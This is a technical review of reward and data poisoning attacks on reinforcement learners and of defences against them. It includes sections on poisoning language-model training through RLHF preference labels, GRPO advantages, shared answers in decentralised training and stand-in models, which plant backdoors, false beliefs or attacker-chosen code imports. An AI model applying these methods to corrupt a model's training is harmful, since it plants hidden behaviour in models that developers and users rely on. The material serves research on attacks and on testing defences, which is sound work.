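| Task and target policy | Average distance, no attack | Average distance, attack | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, random | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
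| CartPole, expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

The attack always brought the learner closer to the target policy, but not always very close. It also sometimes required large changes to the reward. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, so an average change of 1.2 is larger than the reward itself.

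The attacker also has to choose $\Delta$ without knowing how large it must be. In A and B, a penalty of 0.5 would leave staying better than moving, and the attack would fail. In the researchers' experiments, small penalties sometimes left the learner about as far from the target policy as it was without an attack. The untargeted attacks of Xu and colleagues use the same general approach, replacing the rewards with those of a different, fixed environment.

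Li and colleagues describe an attacker with slightly more knowledge. It doesn't know the learner's algorithm, the rewards or the transition probabilities, but it knows which next states each action can lead to. It can alter both the reward and the next state that the learner sees. With probability $\delta_{s,a}$, it replaces the next state with one drawn at random from the possible next states. In the version of A and B where actions sometimes fail, staying in A normally leads back to A with probability 0.9. If $\delta_{s,a}$ is 0.5, the learner sees this happen with probability 0.7. In the version where actions never fail, each action has only one possible next state, so replacing it this way changes nothing.

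After each observation, the attacker adjusts the rewards and probabilities, aiming to give the target action the highest value in the poisoned environment by a set margin. It calculates these adjustments using the value of the target policy, not the value of the learner's current policy. Li and colleagues tested the attack in a maze and assumed a finite number of states, so their results aren't evidence about deep learners.

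### What the attacker gives up

All these attackers choose a target policy and watch the learner's states, actions and rewards. They differ in what else they know and what they assume.

| Attack | Knowledge before training | Assumption about the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020 | Rewards and dynamics | Average regret goes to zero |
| U2 | Possible states and actions, starting states, discount factor, noise level | Finds a near-optimal policy and rarely acts badly |
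| Rangi and colleagues, rewards only | Range of average rewards, noise level | Regret of order $\sqrt T$ |
| Rangi and colleagues, rewards and actions | Possible states and actions | Regret of order $\sqrt T$ |
| Deep targeted attack | Possible states and actions | Acts almost optimally on most steps in the poisoned environment |
| Li and colleagues | Possible next states for each action | Ends up with the best policy for the data it sees |

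The learner's current policy can affect how long an attack has to last, even if the attacker ignores that policy. Suppose a softmax learner has a single state and a step size of 0.5, and the attacker has changed the rewards so that the reward for staying is 0.11 lower than the reward for moving. If the learner starts out staying with probability 0.99, it needs about 970 steps of average size before it is as likely to move as to stay. If it starts at 0.999, it needs about 9,100. The attacker makes the same changes in both cases but has to keep making them almost ten times as long in the second.

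An attacker who starts late in training faces a similar problem, because the regret bounds assume that all the learner's data come from the poisoned environment. Suppose a learner averages every reward it has received for staying, and has already received 1,000 true rewards of 1. If the attacker then reports −0.11 each time, the learner must stay about 9,000 more times before the average falls below 0.

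The assumption that the learner is competent may also explain part of the advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for an attacker who reads the Q-table. Their learner explored by occasionally taking a random action, which rarely brought it to distant cells. The algorithms named in the U2 paper explore deliberately, and their regret grows only polynomially with the number of states. A non-adaptive attack would probably work much faster on such a learner than on one that explores at random, so reading the learner's internal state is most useful when the learner explores badly.

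Zhang and colleagues made the closest like-for-like comparison by giving adaptive and non-adaptive attackers the same limit on each reward change, but their adaptive attacker knew the Q-table exactly. For deep learners, the only direct comparison is the earlier one between the targeted attack and white-box VA2C-P. It gave the two attackers different knowledge and used only target policies that take the same action in every state, which are unusually simple to teach. TEPA's controllers worked on several learning algorithms, but they needed the learner's policy or an inferred version of it.

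The theoretical results don't fill this gap, because they use different measures. Zhang and colleagues cap each reward change and count the steps before the learner adopts the target policy. U2's bound adds up the reward changes and the steps on which the learner departs from the target policy, over many learners. Converting either measure into the other requires knowing more about the learner.

No published experiment appears to compare an attack that uses an imperfect policy estimate with one that uses none, under the same budget. Researchers could run VA2C-P, with increasingly inaccurate estimates, and the deep targeted attack against the same learner, using the same target policy and limits on reward changes. The error at which VA2C-P stopped outperforming the deep targeted attack would show how accurate an estimate must be to be useful.

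## How does this apply to reinforcement learning of language models?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives the probability of each possible next token. The reward usually comes only when the answer is complete. Whether an attacker needs to keep track of the current policy depends mainly on where the answers and their scores come from.

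### Preferences collected in advance

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The comparisons often exist before this training starts. The attacker in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* flips labels in such a fixed dataset and can't add pairs or change rewards directly. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) instead studies the smallest number of comparisons an attacker must add to bring the final policy within a chosen distance of the target policy.

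Both problems resemble the batch attack on states A and B. The attacker has to predict which policy the learner will end up with, but it makes all its changes before training starts, so it doesn't need to track the policy from one update to the next. A few changes can be enough. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor.

The current policy matters more when the preferences concern answers that the model has just written. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who is an ordinary user of a chatbot. The attacker chooses prompts and votes on the replies, but the model writes them. The attacker therefore can't vote for a reply that the model never gives, and voting for one that it always gives doesn't change the policy. Under the softmax update described earlier, the average effect of rewarding a reply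 that the model gives with probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.1$ or $0.9$.

The attacker uses prompts designed to make the wanted reply and an ordinary one about equally likely, rather than estimating the wanted reply's probability, $p$. The wanted reply appeared 43% of the time with GPT-5, about 47% with Qwen2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B. Even at 68%, $p(1-p)$ is 87% of its maximum, so the attacker loses little by missing 50%.

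Hillel and colleagues then trained Zephyr on 2,000 simulated feedback records, a tenth of them poisoned. In multiple-choice questions, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal between 51% and 65% of the time, depending on the prompts, up from 5% before. In open-ended questions, it went back to its original answers. When 5,000 of 10,000 records were poisoned, the false claims appeared in 16% of open-ended replies.

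### How GRPO scores an answer

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) generates its data during training by sampling a group of answers to each prompt from the current policy. In training with *verifiable rewards*, a program checks each answer against a known solution or a set of tests and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this setup has no preference labels to poison. An attacker must instead tamper with the prompts, the answers or the checking program.

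GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The result is the answer's *normalised advantage*. If it is positive, the update makes the answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. The average reward is then $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. As Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows, a correct answer has an advantage of

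$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

and a wrong answer has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

| Success rate $p$ | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | −0.33 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −3 | 0.3 |

According to *Goldilocks RL* (2026), the combined influence of all the answers to a prompt is proportional to the last column, so it peaks at a success rate of one half.

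An attacker with an old value of $p$ will misjudge these advantages. Suppose it measured a success rate of 0.1 and the model has since improved to 0.5. The attacker expects a correct answer to have an advantage of 3, but the real advantage is 1. If the model has reached 0.9, the attacker overestimates the advantage ninefold. As with the softmax learner, the effect of an error in $p$ depends on more than its size. If the attacker believes $p$ is 0.1 and it is really 0.02, the advantage is 7 instead of 3. An error of the same size matters much less when the attacker believes 0.5 and the truth is 0.58, since the advantage is then 0.85 instead of 1.

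This calculation needs only one number per prompt, which is much easier to estimate than the probability of every token. Predicting how the update will change the model's text still requires the token probabilities and other information.

Even an attacker who knows $p$ exactly can't be sure of the advantages in a particular group. With twelve answers and $p = 0.1$, about 28% of groups contain no correct answer, and every advantage in them is zero. If one of the twelve answers is correct, its advantage is 3.3, and if three are correct, each has an advantage of 1.7. The advantage formula also depends on the variant of GRPO. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes one, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A correct answer's advantage is then $1-p$, so an attacker who believes $p$ is 0.1 when it is 0.5 overestimates the advantage by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.

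### Answers from an older or different policy

Training often makes several updates on the same answers, so the policy being trained is no longer the one that generated them. Like PPO, GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token's advantage by the clipped ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2, a token in a correct answer stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a wrong answer stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

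| Token's old and current probability | Ratio | Weight in a correct answer | Weight in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.5, then 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5, then 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

An attacker therefore needs to know both the old and current policies to predict how an old answer will affect training, and a small error can change the prediction when the ratio is near the edge of the range. Suppose the old probability of a token in a correct answer was 0.5 and the current one is 0.61. The ratio is 1.22, so the token contributes nothing. An attacker who estimates the current probability as 0.59 gets a ratio of 1.18 and expects the token to contribute in full.

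The correction works only if the learner uses the probabilities of the policy that wrote the text. Suppose an attacker writes, with probability 1, a token that the model would choose with probability 0.001. The correct ratio is then 0.001, so the token should have almost no influence. If the learner treats the text as its own, the ratio is 1 and the token gets a thousand times the weight it should.

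### Poisoning through shared answers

This happens in the decentralised training that *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) attacks. Several participants train models together by exchanging written answers, and each scores all the answers and updates its own model. The learner treats the answers it receives as samples from its own policy. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so if the final result is correct, the update also reinforces any unwanted text in the answer.

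In the main experiments, one participant in four was malicious. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, and each prompt had twelve answers. Blagoev and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. The attacks had different goals:

| What the honest models learned to do | Result within 100 iterations |
|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% of answers, after about 40 iterations |
| Calculate 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 as 5 | About 90% |
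| Import a code library chosen by the attacker | Just over 50% |
| Write unnecessarily long answers | Length more than doubled |

The attackers knew the reward function and the correct results, and had access to worked solutions they could edit. They didn't use an estimate of the honest models' success rate to plan their changes. Only the attack on answer length took its text from the model being trained. In another test, the attackers didn't have the correct results, so they generated several answers and used the most common result. Both attacks tested this way still worked.

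The success rate of the honest models can still affect the attack's strength. Suppose three of the twelve answers to a prompt are poisoned, and all three have the correct result. If none of the other nine is correct, each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73. If six of them are correct, the advantage is only 0.58. Blagoev and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. Most of their attacks also took longer to succeed on the larger models, which had 3 billion parameters, and they attribute the delay to those models' better answers. However, the attack on answer length worked better on the larger models, and the two sizes may differ in other ways that affect learning.

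An attacker who supplies every answer to a prompt doesn't face this uncertainty, because the attacker alone determines the group's average. This may explain why such attacks remained almost as effective when the attacker's share of participants fell, while attacks in which everyone answered the same prompts failed at very low shares.

The current policy matters again if a filter uses it to screen answers. When all participants held the same model, Blagoev and colleagues tested a rule that accepted an answer only if each token was among the model's 50 most likely choices, so whether a poisoned answer passed depended on the policy at that moment. The rule stopped the inserted phrase and the code library, but not the false sums or the long answers.

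### Choosing poisoned prompts with stand-in models

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much knowing the model helps an attacker. The attacker adds about 200 prompts to the training set without knowing the learner's architecture, and selects them by testing candidates on other models. Leaving out a selection step based on how much those models' scores varied lowered the attack's success rate by 16 to 19 percentage points.

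For right/wrong scores, that variation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of success, so the step favours prompts on which the stand-ins succeed about half the time. The result suggests that a rough estimate of the learner's initial behaviour is useful. The attacker selects prompts before training, so the experiment doesn't show whether tracking later changes in the learner's behaviour would help.

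The stand-ins came from the Llama 3 family. In the mathematics task, the attack raised the rate of harmful answers by 67 percentage points on a Llama 3 model and by 49 to 62 points on four models from other families. The gap might exist because the stand-ins were more like the Llama 3 model, or because some models learn unwanted behaviour more easily than others.

No published study appears to vary the accuracy of an attacker's policy estimate during the reinforcement learning of a language model. The formulas for advantages and ratios show how an error in that estimate affects the attacker's predictions, but not how much it would reduce the attack's success rate. The attacks on shared answers worked without an estimate of the policy.

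### Stale answers in ordinary training

Researchers have measured the effects of outdated samples in *asynchronous* training, which involves no attacker. Writing long answers takes time, so some systems keep updating the model while a slightly older copy writes the next answers. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the number of updates between refreshes of this copy and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They used no special correction for staleness. In some runs on two Llama models, the reward suddenly collapsed:

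| Learning rate | Refresh every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 |
| 0.0000005 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 |
| 0.0000002 | Stable | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 160 |
| 0.0000001 | Stable | Stable | Collapse at 320 |

The numbers are updates since the start of training. Whether a run collapsed depended on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. Most settings had only one run, though three runs of the larger model at the longest interval gave identical times. The learning rate also affects how quickly an attacker's estimate goes out of date. Song and colleagues bound the distance between the old and new parameters by a quantity proportional to both the number of missed updates and the learning rate.

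Corrections can remove much of the harm that outdated answers do to the learner. In *GAC* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model trained on fresh answers scored 53.8% on average across seven reasoning benchmarks. With answers up to 16 updates old, the paper's method scored 53.7%, while rival methods scored 4 to 5 points lower. Clipping alone may not be enough. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that a single clipping range is either too strict for most tokens or too loose for the most outdated ones.

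These losses don't apply directly to an attacker with an old policy estimate. The learner in these experiments trains on outdated answers, but it can record the probabilities that the older copy assigned to them. The attacker has to predict an update from a policy it can no longer see.

Some apparent effects of staleness have other causes, such as problem difficulty. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of fresh answers were correct, compared with 55.6% of answers that were one update old, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Hard problems lead to longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that discarding the oldest answers may therefore remove the harder problems. An attacker's most outdated records would probably also come from hard problems, where $p$ is small and a correct answer's advantage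 is most sensitive to $p$.

The average success rate can change slowly in ordinary training. In *DORA*, it rose by about 0.11 percentage points per step, so an average that is three steps old would be off by about 0.3 points, although the rate for a single prompt could change faster. An attack can change behaviour much faster. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiment, the inserted phrase spread by an average of about 2.5 percentage points per iteration over the first 40 iterations, although the two experiments measured different behaviour and used different training settings.

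## Can a learner protect itself by being hard to predict?

An attacker who plans with an estimate of the learner's policy tends to do worse when the estimate is poor, so a learner could try to make its policy hard to estimate. It can hide its parameters, random seeds, training records and update times, or add randomness to its actions. Each measure hinders some ways of estimating the policy and leaves others open. None of them stops an attacker who doesn't estimate the policy.

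### What each kind of secrecy hinders

| What the learner hides or randomises | What becomes harder for the attacker | Cost to the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Copying the policy | Outsiders can't inspect or share the model |
| Update rule and step size | Training a replica | Outsiders can't check the training |
| Random seeds | Keeping a replica accurate | Almost none, if the developers keep a private record |
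| Mini-batches | Training a replica and timing an attack | Almost none |
| Update times | Knowing which records are out of date | Slower learning, if updates have to wait |
| Actions | Counting actions and cloning the policy | Lower reward |

Hiding the parameters turns a white-box attacker into a black-box one, but it can still train a replica if it knows the update rule. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues describe a "tapping attacker" that knows only the learner's data. This attacker couldn't use the black-box version of VA2C-P, which has to run the learner's algorithm. Hiding the algorithm would therefore block the published attack, at least until the attacker guessed it correctly.

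A secret step size can disrupt a replica more if it stays constant than if it varies at random. Suppose the attacker thinks each update moves the parameters by 0.05, always in the same direction, but the true step is 0.04. If this error doesn't affect later updates, the replica is off by 1 after 100 updates. If each step is instead 0.04 or 0.06 at random, the errors mostly cancel and the replica is typically off by about 0.1. However, an attacker can discover a constant step size by watching how quickly the learner's behaviour changes.

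Irregular update times would interfere with Behzadan and Munir's attack, which relies on knowing roughly how often the learner refreshes its target network. They would also make it harder for an attacker who counts actions to decide which records to discard. But the attacker could still see a large change in the policy in those records.

### Hidden mini-batches

For learners such as SAC, which train on random samples from a memory, Sun and colleagues distinguish between an attacker who controls the sampled mini-batch and one who can access only the memory. They tested the first attacker on SAC, allowing it to poison every update, and it substantially reduced the learner's reward. They say the second can still influence learning by altering or inserting records, but they report no test of this.

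Hiding the mini-batch might force an attacker to change many more records. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the memory holds 10,000 records and the learner samples 100 for each update. An attacker who controls the mini-batch can poison a fifth of it by changing 20 records. An attacker who can alter only the memory has to change about 2,000 records to poison the same share of an average mini-batch, and can't choose which update the poisoned records will affect.

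But the altered records stay in the memory, and unless the learner replaces them, it uses each one about ten times over the next 1,000 updates. An attacker who altered only the sampled copies would have to make 20,000 changes to poison a fifth of every mini-batch over the same period. So hiding the mini-batches keeps an attacker from timing its changes precisely, but a patient attacker might need fewer changes if it poisons the memory instead.

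### Random actions

Suppose the learner's network stays in state A with probability 0.95. To hide this, the learner uses a coin flip on 20% of its steps to decide whether to stay or move, so it actually stays with probability 0.86. An attacker who knows about the coin flips can recover the network's probability by subtracting 0.1 from the observed frequency of staying and dividing by 0.8.

The correction magnifies sampling noise. With 100 visits, the typical error is about 0.043 instead of 0.022, so the attacker needs about four times as many visits to be as accurate as before. In exchange, the learner loses 0.09 of reward per step, since staying earns 1 and moving earns 0.

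Random actions can also help the attacker. The chance that ten steps in A include at least one move rises from 40% to 78%, so an attacker who wants to reward moving gets an opportunity sooner. The learner also visits rare states more often, which gives the attacker more records from those states.

Randomness helps more clearly when the attacker must act before it sees the learner's choice. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that repeatedly picks an action described by $d$ numbers, whose average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Over $T$ rounds, the attacker changes rewards by a total of $C$. If the attacker must fix the size of each change before seeing the action, the learner's regret can be as low as order $d\sqrt T+\sqrt d\,C$, ignoring logarithms. If the attacker sees the action first, the best possible order is $d\sqrt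 T+dC$. With $d=100$, the factor multiplying $C$ is 10 when the attacker acts first and 100 when it sees the action first.

The learner gets the lower figure only if its choices are random. Liu and colleagues prove that a deterministic learner always faces the higher one, because the attacker can predict its next action. A learner that draws each action at random can therefore resist attack better than one that follows a fixed order, even if both try every action equally often.

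The learner gets this benefit even if the attacker knows the probability of every action, as long as the attacker can't predict which action will be drawn next. But in VA2C-P and most of the other reward attacks described above, the attacker sees the action before changing the reward, so an unpredictable draw gives no such protection.

### What secrecy leaves open

A learner can't hide its actions from someone who has to respond to them, such as a user of a recommendation system. An attacker who sees states and actions can clone the policy without knowing the parameters, seeds or update rule. The TEPA attack eventually succeeded as often when it had to infer the learner's policy as it did in white-box tests, although the task was simple.

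An attack may also transfer from one learner to another, as most of Behzadan and Munir's altered screens did. A learner that hides its policy and learns well is still vulnerable to attacks such as U2, which need no policy estimate.

Research on image classifiers shows how a defence can seem stronger than it is. An *adversarial example* is an image changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient of the classifier's output. Some defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding a processing step that has no gradient or by transforming each image at random.

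Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference whose designers claimed they worked against white-box attackers. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% in four cases. One of the other two defences, which trained the classifier on adversarial examples, kept 47% accuracy.

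When a step in the classifier had no gradient, Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier normally but replaced that step with a similar, smooth one to calculate the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong but still useful, although the attack often needed more iterations. When the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. They knew the distribution of the random choices but not which choices the defence would make.

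An attacker with a replica could likewise simulate the learner's next update with many different seeds and choose the change that works best on average. But unlike a trained classifier, a learner keeps changing while the attacker works, and errors in the replica can build up. Hidden seeds may therefore hinder a training-time attacker more than random transformations hindered the attacks on images. Researchers would have to test this with attacks designed to account for the hidden seeds.

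### A defence based on the attacker's economy

Some defences don't require the policy to be secret. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker knows the environment completely and makes the smallest change to the rewards that gives the target policy a chosen margin over the alternatives. Such an attacker lowers a better alternative only until it trails the target policy by exactly that margin, so the learner should suspect any alternative that trails by that amount.

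Let $\hat R$ be the poisoned rewards, $\pi^\dagger$ the target policy and $\varepsilon$ the margin. $\mathcal A(R,\pi^\dagger,\varepsilon)$ stands for the rewards this attacker would produce if the true rewards were $R$. The learner solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{R}\;\rho(\pi,R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R=\mathcal A(R,\pi^\dagger,\varepsilon).$$

Here $\rho(\pi,R)$ is the policy's total discounted reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The learner considers every set of true rewards that could explain what it sees, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case $\rho$ across those sets.

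Suppose a learner with one state has two actions, *x* and *y*, with true rewards of 1 and 0. The attacker wants the learner to choose *y* and uses a margin of 0.1, so it changes the rewards to 0.45 for *x* and 0.55 for *y*. An undefended learner picks *y* and earns 0. The defended learner sees that the reward for *x* is exactly 0.1 below the reward for *y* and infers that the true rewards are $0.45+\alpha$ and $0.55-\alpha$ for some $\alpha\ge 0$. If it chose *y* more than half the time, a large $\alpha$ would make its reward arbitrarily low. It therefore chooses each action half the time, which earns 0.5 whatever $\alpha$ is.

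Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy's score under the true rewards is at least as high as its score under the poisoned ones. The learner can calculate the poisoned score, so it has a guaranteed minimum. In a chain of four states, the defended policy scored 0.03, compared with 0.34 for the best policy and −0.42 for the target policy. (The paper's caption attributes the −0.42 to the poisoned rewards, apparently by mistake.)

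The learner needs an upper limit on the margin, but not its exact value. If the limit is too low, the defence does nothing. In the example, a learner that expects margins of at most 0.05 concludes that nobody has attacked it and picks *y*. If the limit is high, the learner may distrust true rewards. If the true rewards had been 0.45 and 0.55, the learner would have lost an average of 0.05 in reward per step by splitting its choices.

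An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it. If the learner allows for margins up to 0.2, the attacker can use 0.3, which makes the attack only 18% larger than a margin of 0.1 would. Banihashem and colleagues recognise this problem and leave it for future work. The learner therefore doesn't need to keep its policy secret for the defence to work, but the defence may work better if its settings are secret.

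The theory also assumes that there are finitely many states, that every policy visits all of them, and that the learner knows the dynamics and receives all the poisoned rewards at once. In the experiments, random noise added after the attack weakened the defence, because suspicious alternatives were no longer worse by exactly the margin. Allowing small deviations from that margin helped when rewards were noisy but could lower performance when they were not.

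### Corruption-robust learning

*Corruption-robust* learners make fewer assumptions about how the attacker chooses its changes. Their regret bounds depend on the total corruption $C$, whatever the attacker knows about the policy. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) is an early example in which the attacker knows the learner's past choices but not its next one.

An attacker who sees the next choice can exploit rare actions. Some learners estimate rewards by dividing what they observe by the probability of the action they took. If that probability is 0.01, changing the reward by 1 shifts the estimate by 100, so the attacker should save its budget for such actions. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, replace this estimate with one that doesn't give rare actions such large weights. With $K$ actions,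 their learner's regret is of order

$$\sqrt{dT\log K}+dC,$$

ignoring further logarithms. This holds even if the attacker sees both the action and its true reward before changing the reward. No learner can avoid a loss of order $dC$ in the worst case.

With $d=10$ and a million rounds, a total corruption of 1,000 adds about 10,000 to the bound (ignoring constants and logarithms), or only 0.01 per round. A total corruption of 100,000 adds about 1 per round, so the bound guarantees little or nothing.

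Di and Gu's learner must also know a limit on the corruption in advance. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) shows why this matters for problems in which similar actions have similar rewards. If the learner doesn't know the attacker's budget, then on some problems an attacker who sees the learner's actions can make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A budget of the same order as the learner's regret bound without an attack is enough. The learner could assume a very large budget, but its guarantee weakens as the assumed budget grows.

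These results are for bandits. In episodic reinforcement learning, the robust algorithm mentioned earlier loses its guarantee once $C$ is of order $\sqrt T$, and the attacks of Rangi and colleagues make total changes of that order.

### Training the learner against attackers

A learner can also practise against attackers. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a neural network together with a group of attackers. The network chooses each action from a record of its past actions and rewards. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new task only through this record, and an attacker can mislead it by changing the recorded rewards. During training, the attackers learn to reduce the network's reward, and the network learns to identify the best action from poisoned records.

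In the main test, the network chose among five actions for 500 steps, and the attacker could alter the reward on 40% of steps on average. A non-adaptive attacker applied a fixed change for each action, while an adaptive one could also use the network's past actions and rewards. The table gives the average regret, so lower is better:

| Practice attackers | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack | No attack |
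|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 97.9 | 12.1 |
| Non-adaptive | 22.8 | 88.1 | 13.8 |
| Adaptive | 38.0 | 37.1 | 21.3 |

Learners that practised against non-adaptive attackers gained good protection against them but little against adaptive ones, so a test with only non-adaptive attackers would have made this defence look much better than it was. Learners that practised against adaptive attackers gained similar protection against both kinds, but had higher regret when there was no attack.

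The evaluation was easier for the defence than it could have been, because each attacker had practised on a copy of the defended network with a different random seed. An attacker who practised on the exact network might do more damage. The training method also needs clean environments and examples of the best actions, which developers may not have for their task.

### How to test a defence

Researchers should test a defence against three attackers: one that knows the learner's exact policy, one that has an estimate of it and one that has no estimate. All three should know how the defence works and attack the same learner with the same budget. The first could use white-box VA2C-P. The second could use a replica or a cloned policy, and researchers should measure the error in its estimate throughout training. The third could use the deep targeted attack.

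The researchers should report the three results separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the three attackers reduce the learner's reward by 80%, 60% and 50% without the defence, and by 75%, 10% and 50% with it. The average reduction falls from 63% to 45%, but almost all of that improvement comes from disrupting the second attacker's approximate estimate. The third attacker can still halve the reward without estimating anything.

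Two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list are useful here. The first is that an attacker with the exact policy does less damage than attackers without it. Since it could ignore what it knows and copy their attacks, its own attack needs improvement, and the result is little evidence about the defence. The second is that an attack doesn't become more successful with a much larger budget.

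An unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed, so a failure suggests that the attack was badly designed. This reasoning doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because some environments prevent an attacker from teaching certain policies through rewards alone, as Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues showed. Researchers should therefore check that an undefended learner can be taught the target policy before they credit a defence with stopping the attack.
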